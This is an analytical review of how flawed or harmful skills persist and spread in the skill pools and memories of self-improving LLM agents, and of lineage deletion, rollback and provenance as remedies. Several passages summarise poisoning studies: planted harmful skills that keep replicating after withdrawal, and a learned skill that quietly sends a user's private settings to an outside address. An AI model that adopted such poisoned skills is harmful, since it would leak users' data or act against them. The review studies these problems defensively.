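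Shang and colleagues anticipate this objection and base their case on the shape of the curves rather than any single score. The agent's score rose in every round when new skills were checked, but rose and fell when they weren't. They argue that chance can't produce such a difference on 50 tasks. But the five rounds aren't independent measurements. The loop never removes anything, so if the agent happened to write one very bad skill in round four, it was still there in round five. The second low score is therefore weak evidence that a decline would happen again. Testing that would require restarting the whole loop from scratch several times, and Shang and colleagues report one run of each kind.

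### Other explanations for the decline

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports problems in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, 19 of them hard ones. Some tests required things that the instructions didn't mention, some tasks relied on software that had changed since the benchmark's release, and some allowed too little time or memory. A corrected version, 2.1, appeared in May 2026. Shang and colleagues don't specify which version they used. If it was the original, we would expect about 11 of their 17 hard tasks to have been faulty. Most such faults would affect every round equally and only add noise, but they make the hard tier a weak basis for their claim that bad skills do the most damage on hard tasks. In the table, the agent solved three fewer hard tasks and three fewer medium tasks in round five than in round two.

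Time limits could also have caused part of the decline. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on the corrected benchmark ran out of time. When they gave agents more time, a 20-point gap between two sets of agent software running GPT 5.4 disappeared. A prompt with 179 skills may slow an agent down, so the agent could fail more often even if every skill is sound.

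The token counts are compatible with this. The agent averaged 1.30 million tokens per attempt in round three and 1.19 million in round five, although its prompt had grown by 74 skills. If it rereads the whole prompt at every step, it must have taken fewer steps per attempt. It may have run out of time sooner, or bad advice may have led it to stop too early. Counting the timeouts in each round would help to distinguish between these explanations.

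If the pool was simply too large, deleting almost any skills would help, and lineage removal would do better than source-only removal just because it deletes more. Deleting the same number of skills at random would test this, but Shang and colleagues don't report that control, so we can't tell how much of the 6.7 points depends on having deleted the right skills.

Differences in computing resources alone can change scores by about this much. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than with strict limits, which is nearly as much as the oracle regained. This wouldn't affect the comparison if all of Shang and colleagues' runs used identical settings, but they don't describe the settings.

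### Does lineage removal always beat source-only removal?

Shang and colleagues don't rely on the measurements alone. They also argue that lineage removal must beat source-only removal whenever a flaw has spread. With $R(M)$ for the average success rate over all tasks and $\text{desc}(s)$ for the descendants of a source $s$, they write

$$R(M_r \setminus \{s\}) < R\big(M_r \setminus (\{s\} \cup \text{desc}(s))\big)$$

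The left side is the score after deleting only the source, and the right side is the score after deleting the source and its descendants. According to the paper, the inequality holds whenever at least one descendant has inherited the source's flawed reasoning.

To see what this claims, call the descendants $D$ and the skills outside the lineage $N$. Source-only removal leaves $N \cup D$, and lineage removal leaves $N$. The inequality then becomes

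$$R(N \cup D) < R(N)$$

The agent does worse with the descendants than without them if they do more harm than good overall, and one inherited flaw doesn't guarantee that.

The office agent is a counterexample. Its skills B and C both contain the month-first rule copied from skill A. Suppose there are ten test tasks. Two involve reporting London sales by month, which the agent gets wrong when it uses B. Four involve finding which invoices customers have paid, which the agent does well with C but mostly gets wrong on its own. The last four need none of these skills.

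| Skills left | Sales by month | Paid invoices | Other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 |
| B and C (source-only removal) | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 |
| None (lineage removal) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 |

Both descendants have inherited the flaw, so the paper's condition holds. Removing only the source still gives better performance, because C's method for matching payments helps more on these tasks than the misread dates hurt. With more date tasks and fewer payment tasks, removing the descendants too would be better.

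Useful skills with a harmful part also occur in real agents. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, had agents learn from a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks and found that some of the resulting skills combined a useful procedure with an unsafe step. In one example, a skill for setting up a software project also sends the user's private settings to an outside address. They built a filter that cuts out unsafe passages. In later sessions, it reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed less of its ordinary work because some cuts removed steps it still needed. Deleting the whole skill would remove all of those needed steps.

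In this one pool, the agent scored 5.0 points higher without the descendants than with them, so unless the gap is noise, the descendants as a group seem to have done more harm than good. This result is better treated as a measurement than as a general inequality. The inequality would be true if descendants contributed nothing except the inherited flaw, but hardly any real skill would satisfy that assumption.

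### What did the oracle delete?

Shang and colleagues define every skill from a later round as a descendant, because the source was in the agent's context. By that definition, the git-conflict skill from round three would have 74 descendants, all the skills from rounds four and five. But when they describe this case, they count two, the skills for merging and rebasing. They must have used a narrower rule there, presumably based on the skills' content.

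It is unclear which rule the oracle used, and Shang and colleagues don't report how many skills it left in the pool. Under either rule, the 5.6 points it did not recover are poor evidence of permanent damage.

If the oracle followed the broad definition, it deleted the sources and everything the agent wrote after the round of the earliest source. If that was round three, between 97 and 104 of the 105 skills in the round-three pool would remain. The full pool scored 62%, and we would expect it to score at least as well with some supposedly harmful skills removed. If it was round one, at most 34 skills would remain, and the agent would have lost almost everything it had learned. Either way, no skill that had a deleted source in its context would remain, so the missing points could be due to noise or to the oracle deleting useful skills, but not to flaws inherited from the eight sources.

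If the rule for what counts as a descendant was narrow, somebody had to judge which skills had really inherited something, and the oracle could have missed some, especially those that state the flawed idea in different words. There may also have been harmful skills outside the eight lineages, and the paper's main text doesn't explain how Shang and colleagues found the eight. A pool that was still too large could also have lowered the score. Further deletion might fix all of these problems.

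### The best pool was still there

The strongest objection doesn't depend on what the oracle deleted. Since the agent only ever added skills, each pool contains all the earlier ones. Let $S_4$ and $S_5$ be the skills from rounds four and five, 36 and 38 of them. Then

$$M_3 = M_5 \setminus (S_4 \cup S_5)$$

Deleting these 74 skills from the final pool leaves exactly the pool the agent had after round three. Only the skills carried over from round to round, since the model's weights stayed the same and every attempt started in a fresh container. The deletion would therefore restore the agent that scored 62%, for a recovered share of 100%. A repeat measurement would probably be slightly lower, because the original peak was partly luck.

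If the peak was really in round two, as the tier scores suggest, one would delete 111 skills instead of 74. Either way, one needs to know only the round in which the agent wrote each skill, not which skills are harmful or which descend from which.

Shang and colleagues' claim that "no post-hoc operation can restore the pre-degradation state" is therefore untrue. They found only that one particular deletion rule didn't restore it. Elsewhere they treat the peak pool as something one could have kept, since they compare their method with an "oracle" that stops the agent at its best round. Going back to a saved pool is also an existing practice. The system in *WikiSkill* (2026) returns to its last successful set of skills whenever an update fails its validation test.

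Other systems have improved by removing skills that were already in use. Li describes a travel-planning agent that periodically pruned and merged its library. Without pruning and merging, its pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1% and the library grew to several times the size. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy on spreadsheet tasks at 17.5%. In the next round, the system added two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30.0%. Neither experiment isolates the effect of deletion, because one system also merged skills and the other added some. But if harm from stored skills were generally permanent, such maintenance should have helped much less.

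### How the authors could reply

Going back to round three discards 74 skills, some of which were probably good. But the agent scored about 12 points lower with those 74 skills than without them, so on these tasks the good ones didn't make up for the rest. The experiment doesn't test whether losing them would hurt performance on other tasks.

They could also point out that the peak pool wasn't clean. By their account, the git-conflict skill dates from round three, so restoring the pool would bring it back. If the agent then resumed learning, it could derive the same bad skills again and decline a second time. I think this is their best reply, because it concerns what happens after the score has recovered. One answer would be to restore the old pool and delete the known sources from it before letting the agent continue. Shang and colleagues didn't test this. The experiment would be informative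 because if a restored agent kept declining even without the eight sources, the problem would have to be elsewhere in the loop.

A third, practical reply is that going back to the best round requires knowing which round that was. Shang and colleagues knew because they gave the agent the same 50 tasks every time. An agent in an office gets different work each week, and a falling success rate may only mean that the work has become harder. By the time anyone is sure that the skills are causing the decline, the agent may have added hundreds more, and going back would discard much more than two rounds of learning.

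Finally, they could argue that the right reference is the agent that checked new skills before use, which reached 72%, rather than the peak. Measured against that agent, lineage removal regained only 30% of the loss, and a return to the peak would regain 56%. On this view, deletion cannot recover some of the loss, because it cannot supply the better skills that the agent never wrote. But the agent could learn those skills later from a restored pool, so this loss need not be permanent.

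## When is deleting the source enough?

Deleting a harmful skill is enough only if the effects it left behind fade faster than the system copies them. On Terminal-Bench 2, deleting only the sources recovered 14% of the lost performance, while deleting their descendants as well recovered 54%. This result comes from a single skill pool, so we can't tell from it when to expect such a gap.

### The copying threshold

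The clearest condition comes from research on models that teach each other. Ding, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge Lineage for Federated Unlearning under Mutual Distillation*, consider a large "teacher" model on a server and smaller "student" models on nearby devices. In every round, the students train on the teacher's outputs and the teacher trains on theirs. When someone asks for data to be removed, the usual response is to correct only the teacher, which corresponds to deleting only the source. But the students have already learned from the old teacher, so training on their outputs can restore the removed material to the corrected one.

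Let $r_j[t]$ be the fraction of the removed data's effect that is still present in model $j$ at round $t$. The list of these residuals for all the models then changes as follows:

$$\mathbf{r}[t+1] = W\,\mathbf{r}[t]$$

The entry $w_{ij}$ of the matrix $W$ is the fraction of model $j$'s residual that model $i$ picks up in one round, and $w_{jj}$ is the fraction that model $j$ keeps. If we add up the residuals over all later rounds, we get

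$$\mathbf{r}[0] + W\mathbf{r}[0] + W^2\mathbf{r}[0] + \dots = (I - W)^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}[0]$$

This is the matrix version of the series $1 + a + a^2 + \dots = 1/(1-a)$, which has a finite sum only if $a$ is below one. The largest eigenvalue of $W$ takes the place of $a$ and is the factor by which the residuals grow or shrink per round in the long run. If it is below one, the effect dies out. If it is one or more, and every model can reach every other through some chain of transfers, a residual left in any model is enough for the effect to persist.

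Take one teacher and one student. Each keeps 0.8 of its own residual per round and picks up a fraction $p$ of the other's:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & p \\ p & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is $0.8 + p$, so it is 0.9 for $p = 0.1$ and 1.1 for $p = 0.3$. Suppose the server corrects the teacher completely while the student still has the full effect.

| Rounds after correction | Teacher's residual, $p = 0.1$ | Teacher's residual, $p = 0.3$ |
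|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 19% | 60% |
| 5 | 21% | 79% |
| 7 | 20% | 97% |

With $p = 0.3$, the teacher regains almost the full effect after seven rounds. The formula would soon give residuals above 100%, which is impossible, so in practice the growth would level off.

With $p = 0.1$, the effect dies out slowly. The teacher regains a fifth of it before it starts to fade, and still has 6% after twenty rounds. Summed over both models and all rounds, the effect is ten times the student's starting residual, compared with five times if neither model learned from the other. Even below the threshold, source-only removal may therefore allow a lot of harm before the effect disappears.

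Copying only causes growth if what is copied can return to its source. If the student learns from the teacher but never teaches it, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8 however much the teacher passes on. With $n$ students that each exchange 0.1 with the teacher, the largest eigenvalue is $0.8 + 0.1\sqrt{n}$. It reaches 1 with four students, even though each exchange is as weak as in the case that died out.

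Epidemics follow the same rule. According to *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025), an infection dies out if its transmission rate divided by its recovery rate is below $1/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the contact network. Highly connected individuals, such as the teacher, raise $\lambda_1$.

### Why averaging spreads an effect and distillation copies it

Models in such a group can share what they learned through averaging or distillation. Averaging replaces the weights of several models with their mean. If one of two students has the full effect and the other has none, an equal average leaves each with half. Distillation here means training one model on another's outputs, which doesn't change the model that produced them. The first student therefore keeps the full effect, and the second gains some of it.

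Ding and colleagues prove that averaging alone cannot reach the threshold, provided each model loses part of its residual through its own training. The total can still rise for a while. Suppose one student has a residual of 1 and the other has none. If the affected student counts for 90% of the average, both end up with 0.9, and the total goes from 1 to 1.8. But no model can end up with more than the most affected one had before, so the losses from training eventually bring the total down.

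If a model keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of a residual after its own training, averaging leaves it with at most $\lambda$ times the highest residual in the group. Distillation can exceed this limit because a model can pick up residuals from many senders in the same round. It raises the factor to $\lambda(1 + g)$, where $g$ is the sum of what the model absorbs from all its senders. If all models have $\lambda = 0.8$ and the same $g$, the effect grows once $g$ exceeds 0.25.

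### What happened when only the teacher was corrected

Ding and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter teacher model and 50 much smaller students. The models learned facts about the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, so they couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Training ran for 20 rounds, with a removal request in round ten. The experiment had three versions, and the closest to removing a harmful skill was the one where the request was to remove wrong answers triggered by a particular phrase.

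| What the server corrected | Number corrected | Residual over all models and rounds | Largest rise in the teacher's wrong answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher only (SimNPO) | 1 | 102.1 | 24 points | 7 s |
| Every descendant (FIUn) | 26 | 16.5 | 9 points | 200 s |
| Every descendant (DU) | 26 | 8.2 | 10 points | 192 s |
| Every descendant (UNDO) | 26 | 8.0 | 8 points | 1,036 s |
| Selected descendants (HERD) | 12 | 3.8 | 5 points | 69 s |

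The names in brackets are unlearning methods, and the figures are averages over five runs. After only the teacher was corrected, its rate of wrong answers rose by as much as 24 percentage points within ten rounds. In the other two versions, which removed true facts about some of the authors, the teacher's answers moved back towards the removed ones by only 4.7 and 6.4 points on a 100-point scale of word overlap.

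Correcting every descendant reduced the total residual by 77% to 92% across the three versions, compared with correcting only the teacher. Much of this reduction is unrelated to the effect returning, because the total also counts uncorrected students. The rise in the teacher's own score is better evidence of a return, but it doesn't show that the group was above the threshold, because the teacher's residual also rises in the example with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and is still 16% after ten rounds.

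HERD, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, doesn't correct every descendant. The server keeps a record of who taught whom and calculates a "copy weight" for each model:

$$\boldsymbol{\varphi} = (I - W^\top)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

A model's copy weight is the total residual that one unit of residual left in it will cause, across all models and all later rounds. In the example with $p = 0.1$, it is 10 for both models. The server multiplies each model's copy weight by its estimated residual. It then corrects the set of models that takes the least work to correct while keeping the sum of these products over the uncorrected models below a chosen limit. The server can leave a student uncorrected if its residual will soon fade.

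HERD left 18% to 52% less total residual than UNDO, the strongest alternative, at 6% to 12% of the cost. But UNDO was by far the most expensive way to correct every descendant. DU left only slightly more residual than UNDO in two of the three versions, and HERD cost 36% to 57% as much as DU. HERD's advantage in the teacher's wrong answers is also less certain than it appears in the table. The results move in steps of five points, probably because each run used 20 test prompts. If so, HERD's lead over the three methods that correct every descendant is at most one prompt.

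It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right models, because HERD also screens everything the models send each other after a request and drops outputs that contain the removed material. This lowers the eigenvalue, and the methods that correct every descendant had no such filter. There is some separate evidence for choosing models by their copy weights. When Ding and colleagues chose them by distance from the source instead, the residual exceeded the limit at seven of the ten limits they tried.

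### When the effect returns through new data

An effect can also return through data that an agent collected before the removal. Ding, Huang and Dong (2026), in *When Unlearning Fails*, studied simulated robots that share a model and train it on their own successful attempts. After five rounds, the researchers removed some of the original data and followed the robots for eight more rounds. The deleted behaviour returned even when the model was retrained from the start on the remaining data, because those data included attempts by the old model.

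The evidence that deleted behaviour can return is strongest when a whole task is removed. With the smaller of two robot models, retraining restored the deleted behaviour to its full earlier rate, while a model never trained on the task didn't show it at all. When single attempts were removed, the retrained model reached 93% of the earlier rate. But a model never trained on those attempts, or anything derived from them, reached 62%, so most of the apparent return was behaviour the robots would have learned anyway.

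MUTE corrects the model and also sets aside suspect attempts. It reduced the rate for the deleted task to zero, but its score for ranking attempts was little better than chance at identifying those the deleted data had influenced. It worked because it set aside almost everything the robots had collected since that data entered training.

### Skills in a pool do not fade

The threshold assumes that each model gradually loses the effect as it trains on other things. But a skill stored as text stays intact from one round to the next unless something deletes or replaces it, so it can outlast its source without being copied again.

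In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted the records of earlier runs from which harmful skills in an agent's skill pool had been derived. Out of 25 tasks, the agent selected a harmful skill on ten before the deletion and on eight afterwards, which they report as 80.0% of the harmful behaviour persisting.

Deleting the records didn't change the skill pool, so all ten cases should have persisted. Only eight did, probably because of chance in how the agent picked skills or how the judge classified the cases. The 95% interval for eight out of ten is 44% to 97%, so the precise figure means little. Deleting the records still had some use, because the agent behaved harmfully on 17 of the 25 tasks when the records themselves were in its context. But it had no detectable effect on the skills already made from them.

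The experiment was also limited to one language model. It counted a task as harmful if the agent selected a skill that text patterns and an LLM judge classed as a violation. The agent didn't carry out the actions, so we don't know how often it would have done real damage.

Deleted content can also come back from outside its lineage. *MemCut* (2026) deleted personal facts from agents' memories, along with everything derived from the conversations in which users had disclosed them. The facts could still be worked out from the remaining memories in 85% to 99% of cases, compared with 94% to 100% before the deletion. Most of the indirect evidence came from other conversations. The same could happen with skills: if the office agent keeps seeing mostly American spreadsheets, it may write the month-first rule again even after somebody has deleted the whole lineage. The equation for $\mathbf{r}$ leaves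 this out because it assumes nothing new enters from outside.

### Why copies kept spreading in some agents and not in others

In most skill pools the number of copies isn't fixed, so it is more natural to ask how many new copies each existing copy produces per round. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, write this number as

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here $q$ is the number of tasks per round on which the agent retrieves a given copy, $c$ is the probability that it then writes another, and $\phi$ is the share of new copies that survive when the pool replaces old skills. As with the eigenvalue, copies die out on average if $\rho$ is below one and can keep spreading if it is above one.

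Wu and colleagues planted eight harmful skills among 232 harmless ones and had six models work on 153 programming tasks. They then withdrew the planted skills and ran five more rounds, replacing half the pool each time. In every round, they counted the tasks where the agent added a new harmful copy to the pool. The table shows the growth per round that their formula predicted and the growth they observed.

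| Model | $c$ | $q$ | Predicted growth | Observed growth | Rate after five rounds, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.44 | 18.3 | 7.33 | 1.15 | 197% |
| Gemma4 | 0.32 | 18.5 | 4.44 | 1.04 | 119% |
| Devstral | 0.52 | 16.7 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 92% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.20 | 6.5 | 1.30 | 0.87 | 50% |
| MiniMax | 0.31 | 5.9 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.45 | 12.3 | 5.51 | 0.46 | 2% |

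Three of the six models kept producing harmful copies at about the old rate or above it. Two returned to baseline immediately, and GPT-OSS declined gradually. Qwen3 showed the clearest increase, ending up writing a harmful copy on 68% of tasks. Gemma4's rate rose by about seven tasks out of 153, which could be noise. Devstral's rate fell slightly, but at that pace it would take about 40 rounds to halve.

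The two collapsing models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, never retrieved one of their own harmful copies in 765 opportunities each, while the other four did so between 287 and 741 times. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general-purpose skills that kept matching unrelated tasks, while the copies written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax were more specialised. How readily a model copied doesn't explain these differences, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied about as readily as Qwen3, yet its copies disappeared. Retrieval alone isn't enough for copies to persist, since GPT-OSS retrieved its copies and still declined, perhaps because it copied least often.

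The formula forecast growth poorly. It gave all six models values above one, meaning the copies should spread in every model. Its predictions were 1.5 to 12 times the observed growth, and it ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro above Gemma4. The main problem is probably $q$, which Wu and colleagues measured by adding each copy to the original pool by itself. In the real pool, the copies competed with each other and with everything else the agent had written. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies would each have come up on about 12 tasks when tested alone, but they never came up in the real pool. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's own harmless skills crowded them out, though they haven't tested this. If so, this is the same shadowing that hides useful skills in large pools.

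The results may not carry over to ordinary mistakes, because the planted skills were deliberate attacks. Xiong and colleagues found that agents repeat ordinary mistakes too, but they didn't measure how many new errors each stored error produced, so we can't tell whether the errors would die out. Chen and colleagues also point out that Wu and colleagues' finding depends on the five-round replacement procedure. The experiment counted harmful copies rather than failed tasks, so we don't know what share of lost performance would come back.

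Copies that stopped spreading may only have been dormant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's copies were easy to retrieve when they had little competition, so cleaning up the rest of the pool could bring any surviving ones back into use. An agent like the one Shang and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench 2 lacks both protections that helped here. It never replaces old skills, so copies can't drop out, and it reads the whole pool on every task, so they can't be crowded out. Once a flaw has reached the descendants, such an agent will keep reading it until somebody removes or repairs them.

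## Which descendants have to be removed?

Lineage removal can delete sound skills along with flawed ones, or leave flawed ones in the pool, depending on how broadly a system defines a descendant. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* that only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a wrong fact needed repair, and that nearly all of these could be found using a record of half the lineage. But their agents stored yes-or-no answers that followed from exact rules, and it is unclear whether the same holds for skills written in prose.

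### Three ways to record provenance

Suppose the office agent can see two older skills when it writes skill C, which covers reminders for overdue invoices. The older skills are skill A, the month-first date rule, and one about writing polite emails. There are three ways to record where C came from.

- *Everything in view*: the software that assembles the agent's prompt logs what was in it, so C descends from both older skills.
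- *Judged support*: a model reads C and names the skills it rests on, probably only A.
- *Counterfactual test*: somebody hides A, has the agent write C again, and counts A as a parent if the month-first rule disappears.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in LLM agents, calls a link "instrumented" if the software logs it directly, "inferred" if a person or model works it out later, and "declared" if the agent reports it itself. Declared links are the weakest evidence because an agent can cite something it never used. Logs show what the agent had available, but finding out what it depended on requires a replay or a similar test.

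The counterfactual test can miss real descent. If the agent's past work is full of American spreadsheets, it may write the month-first rule again even with A hidden. The test would then show no descent from A, even though the agent had copied the rule from it. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when two skills share a flaw.

### The cost of counting everything in view

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measured how much an agent loses under the first rule. A small LLM read five long conversations one session at a time and stored summaries and facts as memories. With each session, it also received the three most similar memories from earlier sessions. It wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns (single messages). Deleting a random 1% of the turns, about 28 messages, along with everything derived from them, erased 74.8% of the memories. Deleting 5% erased 99.0%.

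The strict rule does have a benefit. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in the conversations and tried to recover them after deletion.

| What they deleted | Items erased | Secrets that left a recoverable trace |
|---|---|---|
| Only the messages with the secrets | 35 | 22 |
| Also descendants, counting three likely parents per memory | 56 | 3 |
| Also descendants, counting everything in view | 526 | 0 |

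The middle row is a crude form of judged support, which counts the three items in view closest in meaning to the new memory. It left no exact secret behind, but in three cases a surviving memory still mentioned the topic. Counting everything in view guarantees that nothing the model wrote can depend on a message it never saw, directly or through other memories. The guarantee doesn't cover information that other messages repeat or that the model already knew.

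The size of the loss follows from a short calculation. Call the number of original turns behind a memory its *fan-in*, $f$, and suppose that each turn has the same independent chance $p$ of deletion. The memory survives only if all $f$ turns do. Each survives with probability $1-p$, so

$$P(\text{memory survives}) = (1-p)^f$$

On two of the conversations, the average fan-in was 126. With $p = 0.01$, a memory with that fan-in survives with probability $0.99^{126} \approx 0.28$, which would mean a loss of 72%. The measured loss was 64.4%. Most of the gap comes from using an average fan-in. For example, two memories built on 26 and 226 turns also have an average fan-in of 126, but their survival probabilities are 77% and 10%, which average 44% rather than 28%. Ameur and colleagues applied the formula to each memory's own fan-in and got a loss of 67.3%. The remaining difference could easily be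 chance, since 1% of these two conversations is only about eight turns.

They then had the same model write facts from windows of four turns, without showing it any earlier memories. The average fan-in fell to 3.8, for which the formula gives a survival chance of $0.99^{3.8} \approx 0.96$. The measured loss fell from 64.4% to 3.9%. With a larger model on ten conversations, it fell from 73.0% to 3.8%. Even before any deletion, the larger model's answers on this task were slightly better with the small windows.

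This would be harder with skills. A fact in a conversation often fits into four messages, but an agent usually distils a skill from long records of its work, and it may need to see older skills to build on them. Even if an agent sees only five older skills when it writes each new one, as in Voyager, a skill can have up to $5 + 25 + 125 = 155$ ancestors within three generations. An agent that reads its whole pool, like Shang and colleagues', has the largest possible fan-in.

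The strict rule is also meant to ensure that nothing about a deleted message can leak, so Ameur and colleagues count any possible influence. Restoring performance only requires removing the descendants that are wrong.

### Descendants that are still right

Chae and colleagues separate three groups that a lineage record usually treats as one. Suppose an agent has stored a conclusion $v$. Let $F_v(X)$ be the right answer given the facts $X$, and let $y_v$ be the answer in memory. Correcting one fact then changes the facts from $X^-$ to $X^+$.

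- $v$ is a *structural descendant* if the corrected fact was among its inputs, directly or through other conclusions.
- It is *update-sensitive* if the right answer changes, so that $F_v(X^-) \neq F_v(X^+)$.
- It is *stale* if the stored answer is now wrong, so that $y_v \neq F_v(X^+)$.

Say the office agent follows the rule that a customer may buy on credit if they paid their last invoice on time *or* have a bank guarantee. Its records show an on-time payment. Then somebody finds that the payment was late and corrects the record. The effect on the agent's stored conclusion about credit depends on whether the customer has a guarantee and whether the agent had applied the rule correctly.

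| Guarantee? | Right answer, before and after | Stored answer | Update-sensitive? | Stale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, yes | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes, no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes, no | No (by mistake) | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes, yes | No (by mistake) | No | Yes |

The conclusion is a structural descendant of the payment record in every row, but it needs repair only in the second and fourth. In the third row, the agent's earlier mistake happens to give the correct conclusion now.

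### Certificates

Knowing which conclusions are stale would require recomputing every answer, which a provenance record is supposed to avoid. Chae and colleagues show that a record can omit many links and still lead to every stale conclusion, provided it keeps the right links.

They use a *certificate*, which is a set of inputs whose values settle the answer whatever the other inputs are. If the customer paid on time and also has a guarantee, the guarantee by itself is a certificate for "yes". Suppose the system records only the link from the guarantee to the stored "yes". If the payment record is then corrected to show that the payment was late, no link leads from it to the "yes", but "yes" is still right. If the bank later withdraws the guarantee, the agent follows the link, works out the answer again from both inputs, finds the late payment and stores "no".

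A counterfactual test fails on the same example. While both inputs are true, changing either one alone leaves the answer at "yes", so the test records no link between the answer and either input. Once the payment turns out to be late and the guarantee is gone, the stored "yes" is wrong, but the record can't be used to find it. For 21% of the stored answers in Chae and colleagues' experiment, changing any one input alone would have left the answer the same.

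One certificate per conclusion is provably enough, through any series of corrections. The agent recomputes the answer if an input in the certificate changes; otherwise, the old answer must still hold. The same reasoning applies, level by level, to conclusions built on other conclusions. The proof assumes that the rules are exact and stay the same, that the agent applies them correctly, and that it can see all the inputs again when it recomputes, including those without a recorded link.

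The rule determines how many links can be left out. An "or" needs one true input, and "at least two of these four" needs two. A sum needs all its inputs, because changing any of them changes the total.

### Fifty simulated supply chains

Chae and colleagues tested this in 50 simulated episodes. In each one, an assistant receives 24 facts about invented companies, such as whether a port is open or disrupted. Six are wrong, and an audit corrects each of these twenty steps after it arrives. By then, an LLM has answered yes-or-no questions using explicit rules and stored its answers. Some questions build on earlier answers, in chains of up to five levels.

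Keeping a stale conclusion in memory lowered accuracy from 0.996 to 0.907 on 462 questions asked after a correction. When the researchers replaced the stale conclusion with an unrelated one of the same form and length, accuracy was 0.991, so the stale conclusion's content must have caused the errors.

Deleting the entire lineage didn't help. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 0.71 wrong answers per episode when all the descendants were removed and none were rebuilt, compared with 0.53 when everything was left in place. For DeepSeek Flash, the figures were 0.65 and 0.47. These differences are small compared with their uncertainty, but a plausible reason for them is that later questions relied on sound conclusions that had also been deleted. Only 26% of the descendants were stale when a correction reached them, so deleting the lineage removed almost three sound conclusions for every wrong one.

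The main experiment compared five provenance records. With each one, the assistant started from a corrected fact, followed the recorded links, and recomputed every conclusion it reached. In cells with two figures, the first is for Luna and the second is for DeepSeek.

| Links in the record | Share of true links | Stale conclusions reached | Still stale at the end | Recomputed per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
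| All inputs that the rule uses | 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 8.2, 8.2 |
| Inputs that an LLM judged to matter | 69%, 69% | 98%, 100% | 1%, 0% | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Inputs that point the same way as the answer | 68%, 68% | 97%, 100% | 2%, 0% | 5.7, 5.8 |
| Inputs that could flip the answer alone | 42%, 43% | 83%, 85% | 17%, 14% | 3.3, 3.3 |
| Random, matched to the LLM's record | 69%, 69% | 66%, 68% | 23%, 21% | 6.2, 6.3 |

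The random record in the last row had as many true and false links for each conclusion as the LLM's record, but it missed a third of the stale conclusions. The LLM's record worked because of which links it kept. It contained a certificate for more than 99.8% of the answers the assistant had worked out correctly.

When the LLM's record misses a link, it also loses every descendant after that link, so it covered less of the lineage as the chains grew longer. With five levels, it reached about half of all descendants, but 95% of the stale ones for Luna and 100% for DeepSeek. Scoring a record by how much of the lineage it covers would therefore penalize it for missing conclusions that were not stale.

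The LLM's record led to about six conclusions per episode, but fewer than three of them were stale. This is harmless if the agent recomputes all of them, because the sound ones come out the same. If the agent deleted them instead, more than half of the deleted conclusions would be sound.

Asking an LLM for the links also took about 102,000 tokens per episode and saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of recomputation. The method would be worthwhile only where recomputing a descendant takes far more computation than answering a yes-or-no question. Writing and testing a skill might, but Chae and colleagues didn't test that.

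A shortcut that takes less work is to leave a conclusion alone as long as at least one of its inputs is unchanged. This repaired nothing in these episodes, because each conclusion had two or four inputs and a single correction always left at least one of them unchanged.

### Why skills are harder

In these episodes, each conclusion had a known rule and one right answer, and the LLM that chose the links could read both the rule and the stored answer. A skill written in prose has no such rule or single right answer. For example, "Read 03/04 as 4 March" is right for the New York office and wrong for London, so there is no truth value to recompute after a correction. To find out whether a descendant has gone bad, one has to run tasks with and without it, which is noisy and expensive.

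A skill can also be partly right, like the office agent's skill C. For text that makes several claims, Chae and colleagues suggest a certificate for each claim. If the claims are stored separately, a correction affects only the claims that depend on the corrected information, whereas a single block of text must include the links for all its claims. Similarly, an agent could store C's payment matching and its date step as separate entries with separate parents, so that only the date step would descend from A. Chae and colleagues leave free-form text for future work, so it is still unclear whether an LLM can choose such links reliably.

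The savings also disappear when there is no redundancy. Chae and colleagues ran a second experiment on MemoryAgentBench, where the agent has to look up a chain of facts, such as a company's founder, the founder's country and that country's capital. If the founder changes, the rest of the chain usually changes too. Updates made between 94% and 100% of the dependent intermediate answers wrong, so nearly the whole lineage needed repair. Leaving these answers in place was much more harmful here. On the 38 questions where an update had made the stored answer wrong, Luna's accuracy was 55.3% with that answer in memory and 92.1% without it. The test used a version in which the model's general knowledge favoured the updated answer, so the damage could be greater elsewhere.

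A skill pool could resemble either experiment. If B and C both copied the month-first rule from A, they are like the lookup chain, and correcting A means correcting both. But many of the skills that an agent writes while it can see A don't involve dates and need no correction. The share that needs removal probably varies a lot between sources, so the quarter that Chae and colleagues found shouldn't be used as an estimate for skills.

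### What existing systems record and delete

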